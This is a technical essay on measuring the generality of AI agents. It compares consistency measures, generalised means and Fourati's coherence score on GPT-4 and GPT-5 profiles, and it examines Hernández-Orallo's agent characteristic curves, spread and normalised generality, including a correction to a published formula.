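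$$C_{\text{out}} = (2m-1)^2 + 4\sigma^2$$

so between two agents with the same mean, the one with *less* even scores across tasks is the more stable. Rabanser and colleagues contrast an agent that reliably solves a fixed 60% of tasks with one that has a 60% chance on every task. The first has an outcome consistency of 1 and the second 0.04. They consider the first far more manageable, because its failures, like the gapped agent's, are avoidable. By any measure of evenness in this section that works on graded scores, the second is the more general.

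An agent whose mean is strictly between 0 and 1 therefore cannot be both fully stable and fully even. It can improve on both at once only if its mean moves further from 0.5. An agent that always fails is trivially consistent, and Rabanser and colleagues note that the same is true of an agent with 100% accuracy. They also find that consistency has improved little across model generations, while other parts of reliability, such as how well a model's stated confidence matches its success rate, have improved noticeably.

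### Sameness of behaviour

Two agents with identical scores may have worked in different ways, and one agent may change its approach from task to task. In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, Banerjee and Raichura (2026) tried to measure this variation using 9,191 records of older AI systems fixing software bugs.

The researchers described the record of each attempt by twelve features, such as the number of steps and the share of steps with errors. They then trained a program to predict from these features whether the attempt had succeeded, and calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the prediction. These twelve amounts form the attempt's signature. The similarity of two signatures is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and -1 if they are opposite. A system's consistency is the average similarity over all pairs of its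 attempts. The researchers also calculated a separate average for repeated attempts at the same task.

| System | Success rate | Similarity over all attempts | Similarity on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.43 | 0.833 | 0.807 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.38 | 0.766 | 0.564 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.814 | too few tasks |
| Llama 405B | 0.26 | 0.071 | 0.348 |
| Llama 70B | 0.17 | 0.065 | 0.305 |
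| Llama 8B | 0.15 | 0.086 | 0.319 |

Each Llama system behaved somewhat consistently when it repeated a task, but its signatures had almost nothing in common across different tasks. Banerjee and Raichura regard this as their main finding, because tests that only repeat the same task would miss it. GPT-4o and Llama 405B had nearly the same success rate but very different consistency, although GPT-4o's figure is based on only 116 attempts.

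The size of the gap between the Llama systems and the others is doubtful. When the researchers standardised the twelve features and compared them directly, all six systems fell between 0.28 and 0.54, and the Llama systems no longer stood apart. All three Llama systems also ran on the same supporting software, which may explain the difference more than the models do. The program that predicted success was only moderately good at it. Given a random success and a random failure, it rated the success higher about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

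Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result is also odd, because its attempts at the same task varied more than its attempts overall. The figure for repeated attempts covers only tasks with at least three attempts, and those tasks may not be typical.

Even a better measure of behaviour would not measure generality. Banerjee and Raichura point out that an agent that fails in the same way on every task is perfectly consistent, so the calamitous agent can get full marks too. It could also get a very low mark by failing differently each time. A "big switch" agent might succeed at every task in the battery but get a low mark because its specialised subprograms work differently on each one.

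## Single scores that reward both level and evenness

The simplest way to rank the calamitous agent last is to score every agent by its minimum, the result on its worst task. The perfect agent then gets 1, the even agent 0.75 and the calamitous agent 0. But the gapped agent and the savant also get 0, so the minimum gives the same score to an agent that completes four tasks in five as to one that completes none.

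It also doesn't reflect most of what an agent learns. If the savant mastered tasks 2, 3 and 4, its minimum would stay at 0 until it made some progress on task 5. Adding a task to the battery can lower the minimum but never raise it, and noise tends to lower it too. Suppose an agent has a true success rate of 0.8 on each of 100 tasks and makes five attempts at each. On at least one task it will almost certainly succeed in at most two attempts, so its measured minimum will be 0.4 or less.

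A threshold rule counts the tasks on which the agent reaches a pass mark. With a mark of 0.7, the perfect and even agents get 5/5, the gapped agent 4/5, the savant 1/5 and the calamitous agent 0/5. That order is sensible, but the rule is just the mean of pass/fail scores. Also, if the mark is raised to 0.8, the even agent drops to 3/5, below the gapped agent.

Threshold rules allow clear guarantees. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent guaranteed to be able to book tickets on at least 80% of airline websites without human help. A customer can understand that, although it doesn't specify which websites the agent might fail on.

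### A higher mean on fewer games

In 2020 the AI company DeepMind introduced Agent57, a program that learns to play Atari video games. DeepMind measured it with human-normalised scores, where random play gets 0% and a typical human player gets 100%. These scores have no fixed upper limit, so a few very high ones can dominate the mean.

The blog post *Agent57* (Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with mean scores using two imaginary agents and twenty tasks. Agent A scores 500% on eight tasks, 200% on four and 0% on the remaining eight, for a mean of 240%. Agent B scores 150% on every task. Agent A has the higher mean, but it reaches human level on only twelve tasks, while agent B does so on all twenty.

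Something similar happened with real programs. In the accompanying paper, also called *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) compared their program with several others on 57 games. They took the results for MuZero, another DeepMind program, from an earlier paper instead of running it again.

| Measure | Agent57 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 4,766% | 5,662% |
| Median score | 1,933% | 2,382% |
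| Games above the human baseline | 57 | 51 |
| Mean with each score capped at 100% | 100% | 89.9% |
| 5th percentile | 117% | 0.03% |

MuZero scored 27,469% on the game Beam Rider but did no better than random play on Venture. Beam Rider alone adds 482 points to MuZero's mean. In Skiing, the human baseline is so close to the best possible result that a flawless player would score only about 108%. That would add less than 2 points, so Skiing has almost no influence on the uncapped mean.

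Capping each score at 100% fixes this. Unlike a pass mark, the cap gives partial credit below human level, but a huge score on one game can't make up for a failure on another. However, a capped mean doesn't reflect any progress beyond the cap. Agent57 has already reached the maximum, although Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge that current programs are far from optimal play in some games.

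The Agent57 paper also reports the 5th percentile, which for 57 games is roughly the third- or fourth-worst score. Like the minimum, it reflects performance on the weakest games, but it doesn't depend on a single game. All these figures describe a learning method rather than a single trained agent, since, as MIT Technology Review pointed out, Agent57 has to retrain for each new game.

### Generalised means

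The minimum and the plain mean are two members of a family of averages called generalised means. To calculate one, raise each score to a power $p$, average the results, and then undo the power:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_j^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the arithmetic mean. With $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average of the scores' reciprocals. The formula is undefined at $p = 0$, but as $p$ approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the $N$th root of the product of the $N$ scores. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the minimum score.

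Lower values of $p$ give weak scores more influence. An agent that scores 1 on four tasks and 0.5 on the fifth has an arithmetic mean of 0.9 and a geometric mean of 0.87. The reciprocals of its scores are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2, which average 1.2, so its harmonic mean is 1/1.2, or 0.83.

Picking one value of $p$ looks arbitrary, so Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, averages over all the values from -1 to 1:

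$$F = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p\,dp$$

This score rewards what he calls "coherent sufficiency", meaning consistently high competence with no domain so weak that it rules out real generality.

If any score is zero, the geometric mean is zero whatever the other scores are, and the harmonic mean requires dividing by zero. Fourati therefore replaces every zero with a small positive number, the floor. The table shows results for the five example agents with a floor of 0.01 and, in the last column, with Fourati's floor of 0.000001.

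| Agent | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Fourati's score | Fourati's score, his floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Even | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gapped | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Savant | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Calamitous | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

This is the order most people would want, with the perfect agent first, the calamitous agent last and the even agent well ahead of the gapped one. But the gapped agent's penalty depends heavily on the floor. Its geometric mean is 0.40 with a floor of 0.01 and 0.025 with a floor of 0.00000001. The savant also gets 0.025 with the higher floor, so lowering the floor can reduce an agent's score as much as doing one task instead of four.

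Fourati's score is less sensitive to the floor, because the formula doesn't need one when $p$ is above 0. The gapped agent's score stays above 0.27 however small the floor is. The choice of floor can still change rankings. With Fourati's floor, an agent that scores 0.3 on every task ranks above the gapped agent, but with a floor of 0.01 it ranks below.

### The GPT-4 and GPT-5 profiles

Fourati developed his score in response to *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which counts a system as AGI only if an adult with a good education would not surpass it in "cognitive versatility" or in proficiency. Versatility here means breadth and proficiency means depth, so the definition requires both evenness and level.

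To turn the definition into a test, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built up from more than a century of test results. From it they derive ten domains and award up to ten points in each. The total, out of 100, is the "AGI Score". Their results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, look like this when each domain is a percentage of its maximum:

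| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 50 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| Mean | 27 | 58 |

The paper's summary gives GPT-5 five points out of ten for working memory, but its detailed results add up to four, which would make the total 57. The definition's website also gives 57, and lists no newer models. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so their profiles are more useful for comparing formulas than for judging current AI.

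The AGI Score weights abilities equally, which makes it an arithmetic mean, so high scores on some abilities can offset a zero on another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a simple total can therefore mislead. They write that an AI with a score of 90% overall but zero for long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They recommend publishing the whole profile next to the total.

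Replacing the plain mean with Fourati's score lowers GPT-4 from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%, which moves GPT-5 from more than halfway to AGI to about a quarter of the way. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 paper on judging claims about AGI, avoids this dispute by interpreting the definition as requiring parity across the full profile, so a system with gaps fails whatever its total. All the formulas are consistent with that verdict, since only a perfect profile scores 100% on any of them, but they differ in how far below 100% they place other systems.

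#### Checking the figures

In his text, Fourati describes the geometric mean as near zero for both models, but his table gives 16% for GPT-5. The product of GPT-5's nine non-zero scores, as fractions, is about 0.0091. Multiplying by the floor of 0.000001 and taking the tenth root gives 0.157, so the table is right and only GPT-4's mean, at 0.2%, is near zero. This result also shows that he applied the floor to scores between 0 and 1. His formula is written for scores between 0 and 100, where the same floor would have given 9.9%.

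A higher floor makes more difference. With a floor of 1%, GPT-5's geometric mean is 39%, and its score on Fourati's measure rises from 24% to 36%. GPT-4's score on that measure rises from 7% to 12%, so GPT-5 still scores about three times as high, but the claim about distance from AGI changes a lot.

Fourati suggests thinking of the floor as the smallest competence a test can detect. That is a good principle, but it doesn't justify a floor of one in a million. Nobody ran close to a million trials per domain, and Hendrycks and colleagues awarded whole points out of ten. Their zero for memory storage could mean an ability of 0% or 1%, a difference worth 12 points on Fourati's scale.

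He also considers an imaginary successor that matches GPT-5 except that it scores 30% on memory storage. Its plain mean would be 61%, only 3 points higher. By my arithmetic, its score on his measure would be about 55%, a gain of 31 points, and well over a third of that gain would come from raising the memory storage score from 0% to 1%. The measure is meant to give large rewards for fixing the worst weakness, but it seems hard to justify giving so much of the reward for a barely detectable improvement.

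As further support, Fourati notes that his figures are close to the models' results on difficult benchmarks. GPT-5 scored about 10% or 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on a hard reasoning test. This is weak evidence, because a benchmark score depends on how hard the questions are. An easier test would have matched the plain mean just as well.

### Seventeen benchmarks

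Fourati's other example uses four models' scores on seventeen benchmarks, taken from Google's evaluation report for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro gets 67% on his measure and has the highest curve at every value of $p$. But it also has the highest plain mean, 72%, and the best result on sixteen of the seventeen benchmarks, so almost any formula would have ranked it first.

GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 are a better test because the two means rank them differently. GPT-5.1 has the higher arithmetic mean, 58.2% to 56.5%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the higher geometric mean, 42.3% to 39.7%. The reversal comes from one benchmark, ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find things on a computer screen. GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% on it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.2%. Without it, GPT-5.1 also has the higher geometric mean, 46.2% to 42.7%.

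This result is good for someone who wants a model to operate a computer, because the geometric mean exposes a failure that the arithmetic mean hides. But geometric means respond to ratios, and a ratio between two tiny scores may mean very little. On a set of hard competition maths problems, GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.6%. In a geometric mean, that difference counts as much as the difference between 50% and 80% on another benchmark.

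### How the list of domains decides the result

None of the seventeen benchmarks tests long-term memory storage, the domain that lowers GPT-5's score the most. Fourati states that any total reflects only the abilities the tests cover. Formulas that penalize weak areas are especially sensitive to which abilities are tested, because leaving out an agent's worst domain removes most of the penalty.

Dropping memory storage from the ten domains raises GPT-5's arithmetic mean from 58% to 64% and its geometric mean from 16% to 59%. Adding domains can lower both means. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, a 2026 paper, compares the ten domains with their source, a list of sixteen broad human abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who also co-authored the definition. The paper reports that the definition leaves out six physical or sensory abilities. If the definition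 had kept all sixteen and GPT-5 had scored zero on the extra six, its arithmetic mean would be 36% and its geometric mean 0.2%.

Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and motors. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but includes physical abilities. It keeps only five domains, four for kinds of reasoning and one for sensing and movement. Its generality score gives half the weight to the average of the four reasoning domains and half to the fifth. A program that reasons perfectly but has no body gets 0.5, as does a robot that senses and moves perfectly but can't reason.

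The score also depends on how designers group abilities into domains. The ten domains contain 47 smaller abilities, and each domain's score is the sum of the points for its abilities. GPT-5 gets 60% for auditory processing because it transcribes speech perfectly and has a fairly good voice, even though it gets nothing for telling speech sounds apart, rhythm or musical judgment. Fourati calculates that a geometric mean of these abilities would be close to zero, so he regards 24% as an upper bound. If we apply a weighted geometric mean directly to all 47 abilities, with his floor, GPT-5 gets about 1% instead of 16%.

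A penalty for weak points gets harsher as the task list becomes more fine-grained, because almost any agent, including most people, will score zero on at least one task if the list is long enough.

### Grades instead of a formula

Another response is to grade level and breadth separately, without combining them in a formula. An early example is *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind. It separates narrow systems from general ones on one axis and grades performance against skilled adults on the other. A system is "competent", for example, if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult, and higher grades require the 90th or 99th percentile. A general system must perform at a given level on most cognitive tasks to earn that grade.

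This handles the calamitous agent well, since it earns no grade on any task, and classes the savant as narrow. But if a score of 0.7 counts as competent, the even and gapped agents are both classed as competent and general, because four tasks in five is "most". "Most" is a threshold, and as usual with thresholds, nobody can say where it should be set.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) separate the properties of AI agents further, treating generality as one of four dimensions alongside autonomy, efficacy (how far the agent can affect its surroundings) and the complexity of the agent's goals. This suits regulators, who may worry more about a narrow but highly autonomous system than about a broad one that only answers questions. However, the grades on each dimension are coarse, and anyone who wants to rank agents must still decide how to trade the dimensions off against each other.

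### When a weak point limits the whole

The argument for penalizing weak points is that abilities depend on one another. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its performance however good the others are. Fourati makes the same point about engineered systems in general and adds that human reasoning depends on working memory.

How true this is depends on the work. Suppose a job consists of the five tasks in the battery, the agent must succeed at all of them, and its chances of success are independent. The probability of finishing the job is then the product of the five scores, which is 0.33 for the even agent and 0 for the gapped one. The geometric mean is the fifth root of that product, so without a floor it ranks agents exactly by their chance of finishing such a job.

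If customers instead bring one task at a time, chosen at random, the probability of success is the arithmetic mean, and the even and gapped agents tie at 0.8. Each formula is right for some kinds of work. Averaging over values of $p$, as Fourati does, is a compromise for someone who doesn't know what the work will be, but it doesn't correspond to any particular job.

Strong abilities can also stand in for weak ones. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "capability contortions" and give two examples. Developers make up for missing long-term memory by letting a model read a very long text each time, and for unreliable recall by giving it a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues consider these workarounds inefficient and brittle, and doubt that they would last through tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. They may be right, but a model that can read a long text may not need long-term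 memory for a task that takes an hour. A formula that treats the missing memory as a near-total failure would then score the model too low.

The domains also overlap. Understanding a film, for instance, takes vision, hearing and working memory, and several of the speed tests involve images or sound. A model with poor vision can therefore lose points in three or four domains, and a penalty for low scores then counts that one weakness several times.

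A high level can also make up for unevenness in any of these scores except the minimum. The agent that scores 1 on four tasks and 0.5 on the fifth beats the even agent on the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means, and therefore on Fourati's score. Many people would prefer the uneven agent, perhaps rightly. But the score then measures something like overall usefulness with a penalty for gaps, so a high value doesn't prove that an agent is even.

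Readers can't tell from a single score whether a model's level or its evenness has changed. Suppose a model scores 0.80 on each of five tasks, and its developer reports that a new version has a geometric mean of 0.87. The new version may score 0.87 on every task, or it may score 1.0 on four tasks and have dropped to 0.5 on the fifth.

Publishing the arithmetic mean as well would help here, because it would be 0.87 in one case and 0.90 in the other. Dividing the geometric mean by the arithmetic mean gives a separate figure for evenness, but it removes the level, so an agent that fails at everything again counts as completely general. With a floor of 0.01 in both means, the even agent gets just under 1, the gapped agent 0.50 and the savant 0.12, while the calamitous agent gets 0.01 divided by 0.01, which is 1.

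## Counting success up to a level of difficulty

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) compares two agents on six tasks, each with four pass/fail items. Agent A passes two items on three of the tasks and three items on the other three. Agent B passes every item on three tasks, three items on a fourth and none on the last two. Both pass 15 of the 24 items, for a mean of 0.625. But the variance of the task scores is 0.016 for agent A and 0.203 for agent B, so agent A looks far more general.

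Sorting the items by difficulty reverses the conclusion. Agent B does consistently well on the easy items, and its success drops sharply on harder ones. Agent A fails some items at every level of difficulty, including all the items from one of the four domains. So agent B fails when items are too hard for it, whereas agent A also fails items no harder than ones it can solve. The variance doesn't reflect this difference because it doesn't account for difficulty.

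Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore adopt the definition from Hernández-Orallo's 2018 report, which already contained most of the mathematics. Under this definition, an agent is fully general only if it "covers all tasks up to an equivalent level of difficulty". Suppose for now that every task has a known difficulty, from 0 to a maximum of $q$.

### The agent characteristic curve

An agent characteristic curve plots an agent's average score on the tasks at each level of difficulty against that difficulty. The height of the curve at difficulty $h$ is written $\psi(h)$ (psi). If the battery has 20 tasks of difficulty 3 and the agent passes 15 of them, then $\psi(3) = 0.75$.

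The idea comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exam questions. Burden and Hernandez-Orallo explain in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* that each question in this theory has a curve showing how likely test-takers of different abilities are to answer it correctly. An agent characteristic curve instead shows how one test-taker does on questions of different difficulty.

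Two agents' curves may cross. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014), which calls them "agent response curves", gives the example of an agent that does worse than another at difficulty 3 but better at difficulty 7.

Capability is the area under the curve:

$$C = \int_0^q \psi(h)\,dh$$

An agent that passes every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond has a capability of 5, as does an agent that passes half the tasks at every difficulty from 0 to 10. Capability has the same units as difficulty, so it roughly measures how far up the difficulty scale the agent gets.

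Capability differs from the mean score because it weights every part of the difficulty scale equally, however many tasks fall there. Burden and Hernandez-Orallo plot the curve of a simple learning program with a mean of 0.28 and a capability of 3.32, on a difficulty scale that runs to about 8. If the tasks had been spread evenly over that scale, a mean of 0.28 would have given a capability of only about 2.2. The battery probably had more hard tasks than easy ones, which lowered the mean.

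The area can also be infinite if the difficulty scale has no upper limit. According to *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015), even a very simple agent may have some success at arbitrarily high difficulties. For instance, an agent that guesses the answers to yes/no questions gets half of them right however hard they are. Hernández-Orallo suggests setting either a maximum difficulty or a pass mark that guessing does not reach.

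### Spread

Capability doesn't reveal whether an agent's successes were on easy tasks or hard ones. For that, multiply the height of the curve at each difficulty by the difficulty itself and add up the results. This gives the first moment, $M$:

$$M = \int_0^q h\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

Dividing $M$ by $C$ gives $H$, which is the average difficulty of the agent's successes. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call it the expected difficulty.

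An agent that passes everything up to difficulty $C$ and nothing beyond has successes spread evenly between 0 and $C$, so its $H$ is $C/2$. No agent with the same capability can have a lower $H$, because the curve can't rise above 1 and so the successes can't all crowd together at the easy end. The amount by which $2H$ exceeds $C$ therefore measures how far the agent is from that ideal. Multiplying this by $C$ and taking the square root gives the spread:

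$$S = \sqrt{C\,(2H - C)} = \sqrt{2M - C^2}$$

Generality, in its raw form, is the reciprocal, $1/S$. The less the spread, the more general the agent.

If an agent has a definite limit in each subject, its spread is the standard deviation of those limits. Suppose an agent passes everything up to difficulty 3 in one subject, 5 in another and 7 in a third, and the battery covers the three subjects equally. Its capability is 5, the average of the limits, and the variance of the limits and $S^2$ are both 2.67. Hernández-Orallo proves a closely related result, that spread equals the standard deviation if the limits follow a bell curve.

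So spread still measures evenness, but it compares limits instead of scores. It also doesn't require sorting tasks by subject, because a neglected subject lowers the curve even if the designer hasn't named it.

However, noise can produce the same curve. An agent whose limit is 3 one day, 5 the next and 7 the day after has the same capability and spread as the agent with three different subjects, even though it may be equally good at all of them. Psychologists study this variation under the name "person reliability", and Hernández-Orallo warns against confusing it with generality. To exclude it, his 2018 version turns each task's expected score into a pass or a fail before drawing the curve. The 2021 version uses average scores, so noise lowers the agent's measured generality.

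The 2018 report includes several artificial curves that show how little the variance has to do with spread.

| Shape of the curve | Capability | Spread | Variance of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 7.45 | 11.37 | 0.21 |
| Gradual fall | 10.51 | 1.82 | 0.24 |
| Steep fall | 10.50 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Steep fall, further to the right | 14.51 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The variance barely changes, while the spread changes by a factor of 45.

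The last two rows also illustrate a property that Hernández-Orallo calls translation. If an agent's whole curve moves to the right by some amount, and the agent passes all the easier tasks to its left, its capability rises by that amount and its spread stays the same. An agent can therefore become more capable without becoming less general. The variance of pass/fail results does not have the translation property.

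### Normalised generality

A spread of 2 is large if difficulties run from 0 to 3 and small if they run from 0 to 100. To allow for this, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare $S^2$ with its value in three cases that all have the same capability. If the agent passes everything up to a limit, $S^2$ is 0. If its success rate is the same at every difficulty, $S^2$ is $C(q-C)$. If it passes only the hardest tasks, $S^2$ is $2C(q-C)$, the highest value possible. Normalised generality, $\gamma$ (the Greek letter gamma), places the agent between these cases:

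$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{S^2}{C\,(q - C)}$$

The formula printed in the 2021 paper is slightly different and seems to contain a mistake. It subtracts the middle value from $S^2$, divides the result by the distance between the middle and highest values, takes the square root and reverses the sign. But for any agent that does better on easy tasks than on hard ones, $S^2$ is below the middle value, so the root is of a negative number. Without the root, the printed formula simplifies to the one above and runs from -1 to +1, as the paper says it should. (Taking the root first and restoring the sign afterwards would also give that range and the same order of agents, but different values in between.)

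Three agents with a capability of 5, on a scale from 0 to 10, show how the measures work:

| Agent | $M$ | $H$ | $S^2$ | $1/S$ | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything up to 5 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 0 | infinite | +1 |
| Passes half the tasks at every difficulty | 25 | 5 | 25 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Passes only tasks above 5 | 37.5 | 7.5 | 50 | 0.14 | -1 |

The second agent's curve, for example, has a constant height of 0.5, so $M$ is half of $10^2/2$, or 25. Then $S^2 = 2 \times 25 - 5^2 = 25$, and $\gamma = 1 - 25/(5 \times 5) = 0$.

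The results for the two agents with means of 0.625 also match what the sorting suggested. Suppose there are two tasks at each of three difficulty levels, and each level covers one unit of the scale. If agent A averages 0.625 at every level, its normalised generality is 0. If agent B averages 1 on the easy tasks, 0.875 on the medium ones and 0 on the hard ones, its normalised generality is 0.95.

A little algebra makes the formula easier to interpret. If $H_{\text{fail}}$ is the average difficulty of the agent's failures, with every difficulty counted equally, then

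$$\gamma = \frac{H_{\text{fail}} - H}{q/2}$$

The first agent's failures have an average difficulty of 7.5 and its successes 2.5. The gap of 5 is half the length of the scale, so the normalised generality $\gamma$ is 1. $\gamma$ is also the probability that a randomly chosen failure was on a harder task than a randomly chosen success, minus the probability that it was on an easier one. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, the failure was on the harder task three times out of four.

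Exam boards use similar statistics to find suspicious results. Hernández-Orallo cites a weak candidate who copied the answers to hard questions from a neighbour, and a strong candidate who misread easy questions because of poor English. He considers the "norm conformity index" one of the closest existing measures to his own. The index counts how many results are out of order. It uses only the order of the questions, so it matches his measure directly only if the questions are evenly spread over the difficulty scale.

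The correlation between success and difficulty is a more familiar measure, but it penalises agents for where their limit lies. Hernández-Orallo notes that even a clean cut-off gives a correlation of only -0.866, which is the value for a cut-off in the middle of the scale. An agent that passes exactly the easiest tenth of the scale gets -0.52, although it is just as general by the definition.

### The perfect and calamitous agents again

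On a scale from 0 to 10, the perfect agent has a capability $C$ of 10 and an $M$ of 50, so $S^2 = 2 \times 50 - 10^2 = 0$. The calamitous agent has a $C$, $M$ and $S^2$ of 0. Both agents therefore have infinite generality by the raw measure $1/S$, and the paradox remains.

The earlier definition in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks (2018)* has the same problem. It measures generality by how much an agent's results vary among tasks of the same difficulty. The paper acknowledged that an agent that is perfect up to difficulty 5 and one that is perfect only up to 2 would both get a generality of infinity. An agent that passes every task above difficulty 5 and none below would also get infinity, because its results don't vary at any single difficulty. Spread avoids this second problem by giving that agent the worst possible result.

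Normalised generality is undefined for both the perfect agent and the calamitous agent, because $C(q-C)$ is 0 when $C$ is 0 or $q$, and the formula then divides 0 by 0. In the version with random pairs, no pair can be picked, because the perfect agent has no failures and the calamitous agent has no successes. As with normalised variance, "undefined" is the right answer, because there is no evidence of how either agent's successes and failures relate to difficulty.

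The two agents have capabilities of 10 and 0. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues always plot capability against spread, and a generality figure quoted alone leaves out this difference.

They also recommend keeping tasks so easy that every agent passes them and tasks so hard that every agent fails them, which most test designers discard. Suppose a designer adds one unit of trivial tasks below the old 10-unit scale and one unit of impossible tasks above it. The agent that used to fail everything now has a capability of 1 out of 12, and the agent that used to pass everything has a capability of 11. Both have a normalised generality of +1.

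So both agents still count as fully general, but this is no longer absurd, because each has passed some tasks and every task it failed was harder than every task it passed. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues ask whether a general system could exist that isn't very intelligent, and suggest a generic assistant that can do only a wide range of simple things. This fairly describes an agent with low capability and high generality. But a program that crashes whenever it starts would fail even the trivial tasks, so its generality would remain undefined.

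#### Two weaknesses of the normalised figure

Adding hard tasks can inflate $\gamma$, because $\gamma$ depends on where the scale ends. The agent that passes only tasks between 5 and 10 gets -1 if the scale stops at 10. If a designer extends the scale to 20 with tasks that the agent fails, $S^2$ is still 50 but $C(q-C)$ rises from 25 to 75, so $\gamma$ becomes +0.33. If the scale runs to 100, $\gamma$ is +0.89. The agent still fails every easy task, but most of its failures are now on impossible tasks, which are harder than the ones it passes.

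A developer could make almost any agent look general by adding tasks that it fails. Adding these tasks doesn't change the raw spread, so the raw spread is a useful check. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use normalised generality to compare results from different difficulty scales, but such comparisons are reliable only if the scales extend about equally far beyond the agents' abilities.

The normalised figure is also unstable when an agent passes or fails nearly every task. Suppose an agent passes 99 out of 100 tasks, spread evenly over the difficulty scale. $\gamma$ is +1 if its one failure is on the hardest task, but -1 if a slip makes it fail the easiest task instead. Measuring $\gamma$ reliably for such an agent therefore takes many repeated attempts.

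### How the other example agents do

Applying the measure to the five example agents requires a difficulty for each of the five tasks. Suppose each task covers two units of a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows normalised generality with task 3 in three different positions. The other tasks stay in the order 1, 2, 4, 5, from easiest to hardest.

| Agent | Capability | Task 3 in the middle | Task 3 hardest | Task 3 easiest |
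|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| Even | 8 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Gapped | 8 | 0 | 1 | -1 |
| Savant | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Calamitous | 0 | undefined | undefined | undefined |

The gapped agent behaves as the definition intends, with a result that runs from +1 to -1 depending on the difficulty of task 3.

The savant gets high marks because the battery has only one task at each difficulty, so nobody can tell a specialist in task 1 from an agent that cannot do anything harder. A better battery would have five subjects, each with tasks at every difficulty. A savant that passed everything in one subject and nothing in the other four would pass a fifth of the tasks at each difficulty. Its curve would be flat, its spread would be 4 and its normalised generality would be 0.

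The even agent's normalised generality is close to 0, which is more worrying because it was supposed to represent the second-best agent, the case that a definition of generality should recognise. An agent that scored exactly 0.8 on every task would also have a spread of 4, the same as the savant with one subject out of five. Flipping a flat curve from 0.8 to 0.2 doesn't change its spread, for the same reason that pass rates of 80% and 20% give the same variance.

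One response is to use pass marks, as in the 2018 version. But the even agent passes every task with a mark of 70% and fails every task with a mark of 90%, so its generality is undefined in both cases. With a mark of 80%, its generality is 0.33 if the tasks are numbered in order of difficulty.

It is better to test the agent on harder tasks. Suppose the agent that scores 0.8 on everything up to 10 fails everything between 10 and 20. Its spread is still 4, but its normalised generality rises from 0 to 0.83. The rise comes from the same dependence on $q$ that inflates the score of an agent with no easy successes. Here it seems more reasonable, because the added tasks show where the agent's ability ends. The original battery showed no such limit, because the agent was 80% reliable throughout.

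### Why a general agent is predictable

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues list two properties that make a fully general agent easy to predict. The first, task transitivity, means that if the agent solves a task, it also solves every easier one. The second, agent transitivity, means that the more capable of two fully general agents solves everything the other solves.

Task transitivity greatly reduces the testing needed to find a fully general agent's limit. If 100 tasks are ordered by difficulty, an evaluator can start in the middle and halve the remaining range each time, so seven tasks are enough. A user who knows that limit and the difficulty of a new task also knows whether the agent will succeed. But somebody must first establish that the agent is fully general, which takes more than seven results.

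Hernández-Orallo calls an agent saturated up to a given difficulty if it passes every task up to that level. Within that range, the agent is as predictable as a fully general one, however erratic it is on harder tasks. For many users, this level may be the most useful number, because they can trust the agent on tasks below it.

Agent transitivity requires more than a higher curve. Suppose one agent passes 30% of the tasks at difficulty 4 and another passes 60%. The second agent fails 40% of those tasks, and these could include every task the first agent passes. Hernández-Orallo shows that transitivity requires the second agent to be saturated up to the highest difficulty at which the first has any success. Real competitions often lack this order. In the general video-game competition, for example, different programs did best on different games.

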